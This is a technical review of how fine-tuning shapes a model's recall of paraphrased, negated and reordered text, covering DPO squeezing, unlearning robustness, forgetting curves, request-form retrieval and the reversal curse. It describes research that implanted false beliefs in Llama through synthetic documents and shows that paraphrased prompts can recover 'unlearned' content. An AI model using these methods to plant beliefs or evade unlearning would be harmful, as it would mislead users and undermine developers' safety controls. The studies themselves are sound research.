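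On MuSR, accuracy rose just as much on problems the model had never trained on in any form, so the model had learned how to approach this kind of problem rather than the answers to particular ones. Higher-quality worked solutions led to larger gains, which also suggests that the model was learning a method. On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the copied problems, while semantic duplicates helped about equally with both halves, though the difference between the two kinds of training on the unseen half is within the margin of error. On HumanEval, semantic duplicates raised accuracy from 55.3% to 67.0%, while exact copies left it at 49.2%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

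Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates on three base models. They fine-tuned one version of each model on 10,000 ordinary examples and a second version on the same set with 500 examples replaced by MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 problems. The table shows the second version's advantage, in percentage points, after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Duplicated problems | Unseen problems |
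|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

Only three to six points of each gain came from training on a version of the particular problem, and the rest came from training on MuSR problems in general. Olmo's advantage was also partly due to the comparison model getting worse at unseen problems between the fifth and tenth passes.

As a control, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on texts from Olmo's training data that had similar embeddings to the test problems but were not duplicates. Accuracy hardly changed on MuSR or MBPP, and they conclude that a similar topic is not enough to raise it. The control is weak for MuSR, however, because the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and none was a MuSR-like problem. Fine-tuning on the training problems raised accuracy on unseen MuSR problems by about 20 points,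 even though the training problems were only similar to the unseen ones, not duplicates of them.

### Why recall and answers can differ

These results fit the idea that recall of exact wording depends on shared words, while answers to questions depend more on shared meaning. A single kind of memory could produce both results. To recite a passage, a model has to predict every token from the exact tokens before it. Training on a paraphrase mainly strengthens recall of the wording it shares with the passage, because the other tokens and their contexts differ. To answer a question, the model may need to predict only a few tokens, and these often stay the same when the question is reworded. For example, a reworded GSM8K problem has the same numerical answer as the original.

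The experiments therefore differ in what was reworded and in what was tested. Shilov and colleagues reworded the text they scored, while Yang and colleagues mostly reworded the text before the answer. A fairer comparison would train a model on paraphrases of one passage, then measure both the likelihood it assigns to the original wording and its answers to questions about the content.

Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of invented biographies and found that the models could give personal details in response to prompts they had not seen in training. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate after training on many paraphrases than after training on the same number of exact copies. This result shows that answers don't depend on repeated wording.

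Tian and Rizoiu found a similar result when they trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models no longer reproduced the posts' inflated number of arrests but still generated the claim that people had been arrested for arson.

A model can also carry an answer over to a text that has similar wording but a different meaning. In the WinoGrande test, the model fills a blank with one of two options. Some questions come in pairs that differ by only a word or two but have opposite answers. For example, the answer to "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big" is "trophy", but if "big" is changed to "small", the answer is "suitcase". Wei and colleagues found that models trained on one question of a pair did worse on the other than on unrelated questions that weren't in their training data. The models had apparently learned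 to associate the answer with the shared words.

A model may also learn to give an answer but not use it in another task. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capitals, and the models gave the false answer to direct questions 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a game that required choosing a card based on a country's capital, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than truthfully trained models. The idea that answers follow meaning therefore applies best to direct questions, though even there wording can matter more than meaning.

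### Training on text that denies a claim

A denial is a harder test because it shares most of the claim's words but has the opposite meaning. Training on "Google never bought YouTube" could make a model more likely to say that Google bought YouTube if the update depends on wording, but should make it less likely to say so if the update depends on meaning.

Where the denial comes in the sentence may matter. "The claim that Google bought YouTube is false" and "The claim that Google bought YouTube is true" are identical up to the last word, so until then the model makes the same predictions and the loss on each token has the same gradient. Both sentences therefore train the model in the same way to predict "YouTube" after "Google bought", and only the final word can teach it the difference. In "It is false that Google bought YouTube", the denial comes before "YouTube", so the model can treat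 this context differently from a plain statement when it predicts that word.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how training on documents affects what a model treats as true. For each of 24 false claims, they generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents supporting it, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these and ordinary web text. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The models applied most of the claims in tasks worded very differently from the documents, such as writing code for a smart oven. Their belief in the claims fell only slightly when they were told that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense.

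Slocum and colleagues also found that marking the training documents as false weakened the effect, but models sometimes still came to believe the claim. Presenting the content as role-play prevented this.

A label works better if earlier training has taught the model to use it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) describes an experiment with definitions such as "xyz means Cleopatra", each marked with one of two random strings. In the first stage of training, questions and answers about the names agreed with the definitions that had one string and contradicted those that had the other. In the second stage, the models learned more from new definitions marked with the string that had marked the accurate definitions. The models had learned to treat the strings much like "the following is true" and "the following is false". So two training texts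 with almost identical wording can have different effects on a model's answers.

A model may also handle negation badly before any training on denials. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared two base models' answers about negated statements with their internal activations. A simple classifier using the activations separated true statements from false ones perfectly. The OLMo 2 base model's answers separated them only weakly, and the Apertus base model's answers tended to get them the wrong way round. Supervised fine-tuning corrected both. An experiment that trains a base model on denials should therefore first check how well the model answers questions about negated statements. Otherwise, an existing problem with negation could look like a belief the model acquired from the denials.

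The results of Slocum and colleagues count against the idea that answers depend only on meaning, but a document marked as false may still contain pages of detail that support the claim. A model could learn from that detail without being misled by shared words. Short denials such as "Google never bought YouTube" would better separate the effects of wording and meaning. After training a model on them, an experimenter could measure the likelihood it assigns to "Google bought YouTube" and also ask it who bought YouTube. If recall depends on wording and answers depend on meaning, the likelihood could rise while the model became less likely to answer "Google".

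## How the likelihood of a rephrased text moves during training

A probe can gain likelihood early in training and lose it before the end, and comparing only the first and last values would miss both changes. Ren and Sutherland therefore measured their probes every 25 updates (100 training examples). They fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. The 5,000 training prompts came from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, two datasets that give each prompt a preferred and a less preferred answer. Supervised fine-tuning used only the preferred answers, for several passes through the data.

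The table shows how the log-likelihood of each kind of response, averaged over 500 of the training prompts, changed during training. Each response was scored as a reply to the original prompt, even if it belonged to a different one. The trends were similar across models.

| Response | Change during supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The trained answer | Rises throughout |
| The trained answer to a different training prompt | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
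| The trained answer, reworded by ChatGPT | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The less preferred answer to the same prompt | Rises slightly, then falls |
| An answer to a prompt outside the training data | Rises slightly, then falls |
| An unrelated English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The trained answer with its words in random order | Falls throughout |

### Upward and downward pressure

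Ren and Sutherland attribute these curves to two opposing pressures. A training step on an answer raises the likelihood of responses with similar gradients and lowers the likelihood of tokens that compete with the trained ones. Early in training, the model's predictions are far from the trained answer, and the upward pressure on a rewording is stronger. As the model learns the answer, this gap shrinks, the upward pressure weakens, and the rewording's likelihood starts to fall.

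This account is incomplete because, in the first-order formula, the gap drives both pressures, so if it only shrank, the curve would flatten instead of turning down. The curve can change direction only if the kernel changes or the mix of tokens that make up the gap does. One plausible reason is that the model first learns what the training answers have in common, such as their tone and layout, which a rewording shares. It would then have the exact choice of words left to learn, and at that stage making the trained answer more likely would make its rewording less likely.

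The other curves also fit the idea of two pressures. Scrambled text shares too little with the trained answer for training to raise its likelihood much, and its likelihood falls as the model becomes more confident about which words normally follow one another. The likelihood of unrelated sentences, such as one about a purple cat dancing at night, usually began to fall earlier than that of answers to unseen prompts. Ren attributes the difference to the answers to unseen prompts being more like the training data, since they are also replies.

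The likelihood of answers to other training prompts keeps rising because the model trains on those answers directly, although after a different prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could cause some hallucinations, in which the model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. However, they base this on the rise in likelihood and did not count how often the models gave such answers.

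### How much of the change is due to the paraphrase

The likelihood of an unrelated sentence also rises and then falls, so this pattern does not show that training on an answer has a particular effect on its rewordings. A better baseline is the response the model gave to the prompt before fine-tuning, which becomes less likely as fine-tuning changes the model. Likelihood fell more slowly for rewordings of the trained answer than for this baseline, and about as fast for rewordings of the less preferred answer.

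When Ren and Sutherland instead trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the less preferred answers, the pattern reversed. The likelihood of reworded preferred answers now fell as fast as the baseline, while that of reworded less preferred answers fell slightly more slowly. This reversal rules out the explanation that one set of rewordings was simply easier to predict. Training on an answer therefore affects the likelihood of its rewordings, but after the first few updates it only slows the fall.

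It is less clear whether shared meaning or shared format causes this effect. ChatGPT had written two versions of each answer, one meant to keep the meaning in different words and the other to keep only the format. The format-keeping versions usually had a higher likelihood, which Ren and Sutherland take as a sign that fine-tuning may favour format over meaning. But a higher likelihood does not show that training changed it more. Asking for different words encourages unusual phrasing, such as "I will endeavor to provide further assistance", which is probably less likely even before training.

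Comparing probes on training prompts with probes on unseen prompts suggests the opposite. The difference was largest for the trained answer, followed by answers to other training prompts, then rewordings that kept the meaning, then rewordings that kept the format. Ren and Sutherland estimated this rough order from the shapes of the curves.

The two versions may also have been too similar for a fair test. One trained answer was "You mentioned something about a cigarette smell, can you tell me what happened?" The version meant to have a different meaning was "Can you provide details on the odor you noticed earlier?", which asks for nearly the same thing.

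Ren and Sutherland also fine-tuned models on other kinds of response and measured how the likelihood of the rest changed. The clearest result was that training on text by ChatGPT strongly affected the likelihood of other ChatGPT texts, whatever they said. Training on ChatGPT's rewording of an answer raised the likelihood of other ChatGPT texts more than that of the original answer. A shared subject cannot explain this, because the original answer was a reply to the same prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the ChatGPT texts are linked by distinctive phrases that ChatGPT uses often. These phrases do not explain why the likelihood of rewordings fell more slowly for the trained answer than for the other answer, since ChatGPT wrote both sets of rewordings.

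### Training that pushes an answer down

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the likelihood of other answers only as a side effect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does so deliberately. Developers often use it after supervised fine-tuning, to train a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

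Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually produced by supervised fine-tuning. The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. Each logarithm measures how far an answer's likelihood has moved from its likelihood under the reference model.

The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-likelihoods, so it can fall even if the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.1. At the start of training, neither log-likelihood has changed and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer's log-likelihood then falls by 20 nats and the rejected answer's falls by 60, the loss drops to 0.02. It would drop by the same amount if the preferred answer's log-likelihood rose by 40 nats and the rejected answer's stayed the same.

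In practice, the preferred answer often becomes less likely. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, its probability rose at first and then fell, and the probability of nearly every other response they tracked fell too. Since probabilities must add up to one, some other text must have become more likely.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland attribute the missing probability to what they call the squeezing effect. In a simple model with fixed features, a step that pushes one answer down raises the logit of every other answer in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of these gets the largest increase. The table shows what one such step does to four possible answers, A to D, at an effective learning rate of 1.

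| Probabilities before (A, B, C, D) | Answer pushed down | Probabilities after (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | D | 0.297, 0.297, 0.297, 0.109 |
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | A | 0.886, 0.069, 0.034, 0.011 |
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | D | 0.957, 0.028, 0.013, 0.002 |

Pushing down a likely answer, or any answer when all are equally likely, raises the others. Pushing down an unlikely answer when another dominates raises the dominant answer and lowers the rest. In the last row, D loses less than 0.01, B and C together lose about 0.05, and A gains all the probability the other three lose. B and C lose probability whether or not they have anything in common with D.

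This last case is common in DPO when people or other models wrote the answers in advance, because the model being trained may assign low probability to many of the rejected answers. DPO lowers their probability further, which strengthens the effect. Sampling the answers from the model itself reduces the problem, since its own answers are more probable.

To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland took the most probable token at each position, given the preferred answer up to that point. The log-likelihood of these tokens rose by 50 nats, from −113 to −63, over eight passes through the data, which was more than the trained answer's gain of about 40 nats during supervised fine-tuning. These tokens do not necessarily form a sensible sentence. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration of probability on them may be why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

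Ren's thesis discusses a gap in this explanation. If a step raises one token and lowers another by the same amount in the same context, the terms that cause squeezing cancel out. In a real pair of answers, the contexts differ once the answers diverge, so the terms cancel only partially. Ren tested this with a small model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before. Training on random sequences as positive examples made the model's predictions flatter. Adding an equal number of negative examples made them more peaked, so pairing the examples had not removed the squeezing.

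Making the rejected answers more likely before DPO should also weaken the effect. Ren and Sutherland did this by including those answers in supervised fine-tuning, and the likelihood of other responses then fell more slowly during DPO. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained the usual way in 69% of comparisons, and Claude 3 in 60%. Before DPO, both judges had slightly preferred the answers of the model trained the usual way.

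### Rewordings of preferred and rejected answers

DPO's upward push on the preferred answer and its downward push on the rejected answer both carried over to rewordings in weaker form, although DPO trained on none of them. The likelihood of the rejected answer fell fastest, followed by that of its rewordings, then rewordings of the preferred answer, and finally the preferred answer itself.

The likelihoods of the two kinds of rewording of the preferred answer fell at a similar speed, so these results do not separate the effect of meaning from that of format either. The general decline was also much larger than under supervised fine-tuning at a similar learning rate. Even the likelihood of scrambled text, which resembled neither answer, fell faster. A fall in a paraphrase's likelihood after DPO is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to avoid the paraphrase's content.

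### Whether unlearning a text lowers its paraphrases

The same problem affects unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular content from a model. One simple method, gradient ascent, updates the model to increase its loss on the unwanted text. If the likelihood of a paraphrase also falls, the model may have lost the content, or it may have become worse at predicting text in general, so a test also needs to include content that the model should keep.

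*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares 13 unlearning methods on original and paraphrased prompts, scoring forgetting and retention separately. Gradient ascent scored 100 for forgetting on both kinds of prompt but 0 for retention, so its success on paraphrases means little. The table shows four methods that are more selective.

| Method | Forgetting, original prompts | Forgetting, paraphrased prompts | Retention, original prompts | Retention, paraphrased prompts |
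|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFRU | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| MMUnlearner | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| SLUG | 95.7 | 74.7 | 21.3 | 49.0 |
| RMU | 54.0 | 98.0 | 40.6 | 4.1 |

With HFRU and MMUnlearner, forgetting carried over to paraphrases without much damage to other content. With SLUG, rewording the prompt recovered some of the forgotten content and also some that the model should have kept. With RMU, by contrast, the model failed on nearly everything once the prompts were reworded. Unlearning can therefore lower the likelihood of paraphrases selectively, but this depends heavily on the method.

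The type of paraphrase may matter as well. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) ranks nine types in English after unlearning with SimNPO, a method related to DPO that lowers the likelihood of unwanted answers. It compares rewordings of the same question in pairs, and the one for which the model gives the correct answer a higher likelihood wins. Rewordings that changed a modal verb won 67.6% of the time, and those that changed the word order won 41.7%. But the modal-verb rewordings had already won 77.7% of the time before unlearning, so much of their advantage did not come from incomplete forgetting. Some other types won more often after unlearning, with changes in subordination rising from 54.5% to 58.8% and changes in sentence structure from 37.3% to 44.2%. Win rates are relative, so they do not measure how far the likelihood of the correct answer fell.

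Testing only one wording can also underestimate what a model knows. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) shows this even for a model that has not unlearned anything, a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3. Adding paraphrased questions and counting the worst case across several versions improved the estimate of how much it knew. After unlearning, a model could therefore fail the original question while much of the knowledge remains accessible. The paraphrases need to differ enough from the original. *SAUL* (2026) instructed a language model to change the sentence structure and avoid copying more than three words in a row.

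How a model first learned the content also affects how well unlearning works. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that unlearning was consistently more effective in models that had learned each piece of knowledge from several paraphrases than in models that had learned it from one description. This held across two unlearning algorithms, three choices of text to unlearn and four combinations of model and dataset. This may be because varied wording leads a model to store the content in a form that its paraphrases share, so an unlearning step on one version also makes the others less likely.

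### How long the gains last

The likelihood of a paraphrase can also fall simply because training moves on to other texts. Chang and colleagues measured this with the invented passages they inserted into OLMo's pretraining. They used GPT-4 to write 15 probes for each passage, 1,800 in all. Five repeated a sentence from the passage, five reworded it, and five required the model to combine several sentences. In one passage, Mars underwent political reform "under Zorgon's leadership". The reworded probe described a political transformation but ended with the same two words, "Zorgon's leadership", and the model was scored only on those words. Competing wordings in the answer therefore had much less effect than in Ren and Sutherland's experiments.

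Some models were trained on the same passage ten times, once every 100 steps. Others were trained on ten paraphrases of it on the same schedule, and a third group was trained on the passage only once. Ordinary pretraining then continued until step 2,000.

Each exposure raised the likelihood of the verbatim, reworded and inference probes, which then fell until the next exposure. The verbatim probes gained most and the inference probes least. When the models saw paraphrases instead of exact copies, the difference between verbatim and reworded probes almost disappeared. Exact copies gave larger immediate gains on every kind of probe, including the reworded ones, but those gains also faded faster. By step 2,000, the likelihoods were similar whether the models had seen exact copies or paraphrases.

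To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated the share R of the highest gain that was left after t further steps. It fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of t:

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

Each doubling of the number of steps therefore removes about the same share of the highest gain. A larger decay constant a means faster forgetting. The table shows this constant for the 7-billion-parameter model after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining.

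| Probe | Exact copies (early / middle / late) | Paraphrases (early / middle / late) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 0.26 / 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.21 / 0.18 |
| Reworded | 0.24 / 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.21 |
| Inference | 0.18 / 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.14 / 0.15 / 0.19 |

The reworded probes lost their gains about as fast as the verbatim ones. Training on paraphrases slowed forgetting at the two earlier stages. At the late stage, it made no difference to the reworded probes, and the inference probes lost their gains faster than after exact copies. The slower loss after exact copies at that stage comes from a lower learning rate, since it disappeared when Chang and colleagues used the same rate throughout.

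With batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, each exposure produced a larger gain, but the gain faded faster. Extrapolation suggests it would disappear after dozens of times fewer training tokens than with the larger batch. Fine-tuning usually uses small batches, so its effects on paraphrases may also fade quickly if training continues on other texts. Larger models gained more from each exposure, but models with more pretraining did not.

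A single exposure to a text may have no measurable effect on a small model. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows in a batch with a row containing a 194-token passage. The passage was about either a real person whose name appeared four times in the training data or an invented person. They tested each passage with eight random seeds and, for each seed, compared how well the two models predicted a passage that only one of them had seen.

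After 50 steps, training on the passage had improved its log-likelihood by 0.039 nats per token for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one, and the gain appeared with all eight seeds. By the end of training, neither difference was detectable. For the invented person, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.025 nats, so the original gain would probably have been detected if it had persisted. For the real person, a difference had to reach 0.079 nats to have the same chance of detection. This is larger than the original gain, so the result does not show that the gain had disappeared.

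Speck and Shepard also had a copy of each model that was trained on neither passage, but using it as the control would have been misleading. At the end of training, the largest difference between a model and this copy, 0.052 nats, was on a passage that neither had been trained on. Their weights had also moved far apart, by about the same distance whether the inserted text was fluent prose or random characters, so a lasting change in the weights is not evidence that a model has retained a text.

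Speck and Shepard did not test paraphrases, so their experiment does not show whether one exposure made rewordings more likely, or for how long. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that any such gain would fade about as fast as the gain on the original wording. But their smallest model had one billion parameters, and at the earliest stage of pretraining its likelihoods were much less stable than the other models'.

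## Asking for trained content in a different form

People may ask a model for trained content in a form that didn't appear in the training text. A request form is the wording and layout of a request, such as a sentence to complete, a question or a list entry. If a model fine-tuned on "The capital of X is Y" fails to complete "- Capital of X:", it may have learned the fact weakly, or it may have learned it well but not learned to retrieve it when prompted with a list entry. To separate these explanations, Jang and colleagues prepared two copies of a model differently, then trained both on the same new facts.

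### Different preparation, identical facts

In the first stage, two copies of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model were trained on 1,000 invented capitals. One copy's training text gave each fact only as a statement. The other's gave each fact in five forms: the statement, "Capital of A: B", a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and "Name the capital of A: B". In the second stage, both copies were trained on another 1,000 capitals, given only as statements and mixed into the same Wikipedia text. Each new fact appeared about eleven times. Because the second stage was identical for both copies, any difference in their answers about the new facts must come from the first.

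The table shows how often each copy wrote the correct capital for a new fact. Only the first request form had appeared in training.

| Request | Prepared with statements only | Prepared with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
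| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Weak learning does not explain the zeros. In the trained form, the two copies' log-likelihoods for the capital's first token differed by only 0.043 nats, which is within the range of chance. When Jang and colleagues made the second stage four times as long, the statement-only copy still answered none of the list requests in any of the eight runs. Training at one-fifth the learning rate gave the same result. The gap between statements and lists widened during training because the copy learned the statements but made no progress on the lists.

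The other copy's success is narrower than the 97.7% figure suggests. The list request differed from one of its five training forms, "Capital of A: B", only in the dash. Two requests, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", share no pair of neighbouring tokens with any of the five, and accuracy on them improved little. Accuracy on "The city that is the capital of X is" fell. The five forms therefore taught this copy to answer similar requests, but not to retrieve a fact however someone asks for it.

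### What carries over from the earlier facts

The preparation worked even when its facts were false or weren't about capitals. In one version, Jang and colleagues paired every country with another country's capital and wrote these false facts as "Capital of A: B". After the usual second stage, the model answered 63.9% of list requests about the new capitals correctly. In another version, the earlier facts were about currencies, and the model answered 90.0% correctly. None of these earlier facts could have helped with the answers, so the model carried over a way of responding to the form. The figure for false capitals may not be lower because they were false, since the two versions also used different forms and amounts of text.

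Presenting even a small share of the new facts in the five forms improved list accuracy on others. In a further test, Jang and colleagues prepared the model with only statements, then presented some of the new facts in the five forms during the second stage. They measured list accuracy on other new facts, which the model had seen only as statements. Accuracy rose to 12.2% when 1% of the facts appeared in the five forms, 38.1% when 5% did, and 74.4% when 20% did. Rewording 5% of the facts as other statements raised it to only 0.3%.

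The contrast between the two kinds of preparation also appeared with currencies, populations, founders of organisations and birth years, and in three other models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It was smallest in Qwen2.5 1.5B, which answered 60.3% of list requests even after preparation with statements only. Jang and colleagues note that the effect depends on what a model already learned about a request form in pretraining. Much larger or instruction-tuned models have been trained on many lists and questions, so they may fail less often, but none of the models here is large enough to test that.

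### The last words before the answer

The statement-only copy did well only when a request ended like the training text. To test this pattern, Jang and colleagues chose sixteen request forms in advance. For each form, they counted how many of the final words of "The capital of X is" came directly before the answer, with the country's name counting as one word. Average accuracy was 2% with one of these words, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four. The list request, the only form with none, scored 0%.

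| Recurring final words | Request | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For X, the capital is | 2.2% |
| 2 | The capital in X is | 89.1% |
| 2 | The seat of government for X is | 16.4% |
| 3 | - Capital of X is | 94.8% |
| 3 | The main city of X is | 18.7% |
| 4 | So the capital of X is | 99.2% |

The number of recurring words is only part of the explanation, because the word "capital" also mattered. Among requests that kept it, average accuracy was 2%, 72%, 92% and 97%. Still, "For X, the capital is" almost always failed, even though it contains "capital" and means the same as the training text, while the less natural "The capital in X is" usually succeeded. Changing the colon at the end of the list request to "is" raised accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8% without changing what the request asked for.

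Adding text further from the answer made little difference. When Jang and colleagues put an unrelated 30-token passage before each request, the list request still failed in the statement-only copy and worked in the other copy. The failures therefore depend on what the model computes at the end of the request.

### The context state

The model predicts the first token of its answer from its hidden state at the last token of the request. Jang and colleagues call this hidden state the context state. Each layer produces its own version, which later layers use to produce theirs.

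To test whether this state controls retrieval, they ran the statement-only copy on the list request, stopped at the fourth layer, replaced the context state with the one that "The capital of X is" produces, and let the computation continue. On facts that the copy could retrieve from statements, accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. Putting the list request's state into the statement lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Accuracy on the list request did not rise when they used a random state of the same length or replaced the state at the country's name instead.

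The transplanted state doesn't supply the capital. A state from a statement about a different country worked almost as well, with 95.1% correct answers for the country in the list request, and a state from a sentence about a currency gave 94.6%. The later layers must therefore still get the country from the earlier part of the request.

The state also contains more than the last word. At the fourth layer, a state from "The weather today is" restored 73.4% of the answers, so much of the effect there comes from the word "is". At the sixth layer, it restored only 1.8%, while a state from a statement about another country still restored 70.1%. By that layer, restoring the answers seems to depend on using a state from a sentence about a particular country or other entity.

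A single direction in the space of hidden states accounts for much of the difference between the two request forms. Jang and colleagues found it by subtracting the state for "The value of X:" from the state for "The value of X is", two phrases that do not mention capitals. Adding this difference to the list request's state raised accuracy from 0.0% to 92.1%. The direction was less essential in Qwen2.5, where removing it from the full correction still left accuracy at 94.4%, which means the model has other ways of handling the list.

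Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, found something similar for instructions that change the task, such as asking for a story's emotion instead of its topic. In language models with up to eight billion parameters and in models that also take images, much of the change in the final token's hidden state was a shift or rotation common to all inputs. These simple changes moved the models' answers towards those for the new instruction. Only a more flexible linear map came close to reproducing how the new instruction grouped the inputs, so a single direction is not always enough.

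### Changing the state while the model learns

The context state also affects what a model learns from a training text. Jang and colleagues trained the statement-only copy on the usual statements but shifted its context state as it learned to predict each capital. They applied no shift for some statements. For the rest, they used other facts to calculate the average difference between the state for a statement and the state for a list entry, a "Capital of A: B" line or a question, and shifted the state by that difference. After training, they removed the shift and tested the model on "The capital of X:", a form they hadn't used to calculate the shifts.

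| Model and facts | No shift | Random shift | Shift towards other forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, capitals | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B, capitals | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, capitals | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |
| Pythia 410M, birth years | 24.6% | 44.5% | 98.3% |

The sentences were the same in every column, so the wording of the training text alone doesn't determine how much an update affects other forms. This result fits the first-order formula, in which a training step affects a probe more if the training and probe contexts have similar hidden states. With the shift, the layers above learned to produce the capital from states like those of a request that ends in a colon. Preparation with five forms may work the same way, since statements and list requests had much more similar context states in the later layers after it than after preparation with statements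 only. This explanation relies on comparing hidden states, and comparing the gradients for the two forms would test it more directly.

The random shift also helped somewhat, especially in Qwen2.5. Possibly any disturbance during training makes the answer depend less on one exact state.

### The reversal curse

All the requests so far give the country first and ask for its capital. Asking for the country whose capital is Y reverses the order, so the words before the answer differ completely from those in training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that models usually fail altogether on such reversed requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 invented facts with the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 with the description first, phrasing each fact 30 ways without changing the order. They then tested the largest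 version, with 175 billion parameters, on wordings not in the training data.

| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 96.7% result shows that a new request form is not always an obstacle. The test prompts included questions such as "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?", while the training texts were statements. This model was over 400 times the size of the small Pythia and was trained on many phrasings of each fact, and either difference could explain the result.

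The reversal failure appeared in the models' likelihoods as well as in their answers. Berglund and colleagues gave the models a description and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in twelve runs across four sizes of GPT-3. In one run of the largest model, for example, the correct name averaged −10.47 nats and the random name −10.28. So there was no sign that training had made the correct name more likely, even by an amount too small to change the answer.

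"The Reversal Curse" tested several remedies within ordinary fine-tuning. The model still failed to recall facts in the reverse order when its training data included other facts in both orders, which might have taught it that facts are reversible. Larger training sets, other training settings and another model family, Llama, did not help. Order also mattered when the training text contained instructions. Llama models trained on "Answer [question] with [answer]" later answered more than 80% of such questions as instructed, but fewer than 7% if the training text put the answer before the question.

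The failure concerns what a model learns in training. If "A is B" is in the prompt, a model such as GPT-4 can easily infer that B is A. Evidence about GPT-4's real-world knowledge is less direct, because nobody outside its developer knows what it was trained on. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues suspect that texts more often mention the celebrity first.

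A fair test of reversal must use a reversed statement that follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that exchanging A and B does not always produce one. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" supports "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son", but not "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's mother", so a model that does not make that last inference has made no error.

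### Why one direction does not bring the other

For probabilities that all come from one consistent table of facts, learning one direction would have to help with the other. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log P(X \mid Y) - \log P(X) = \log P(Y \mid X) - \log P(Y)$$

If P(X) and P(Y) stay the same, a 500-fold rise in the probability of Y given X requires a 500-fold rise in the probability of X given Y. But a language model computes the probability of Y after a text about X and the probability of X after a text about Y from different contexts, and nothing in training forces the two results to be consistent with each other.

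A very small model shows how they can come apart. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, study a transformer with one layer that receives a name s and a relation r. Each has a vector z, and the logits for the answer are

$$\text{logits} = \tfrac{1}{2} W (z_s + z_r)$$

Suppose first that training adjusts W directly. Each name has its own column of W. A step on "Alice's husband is Bob" changes Alice's column and the column for "husband", but not Bob's. The question "Who is Bob's wife?" uses Bob's column and the relation "wife", whose vector is the negative of the one for "husband". The relation contributes the same logits whichever man the question names, and Bob's column is unchanged, so training does not make the model favor Alice over any other wife in the data.

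In a real attention layer, W is the product of two matrices that both change in training, so a training step on Alice could in principle affect Bob's column. Ma and colleagues prove that training only on forward facts still does not teach the model the reverse direction, because it tends towards a solution in which the correct wife has exactly the same logit as every other wife. The proof assumes fixed attention and a single optimal solution, so it explains the mechanism only in a simplified case, not in large models.

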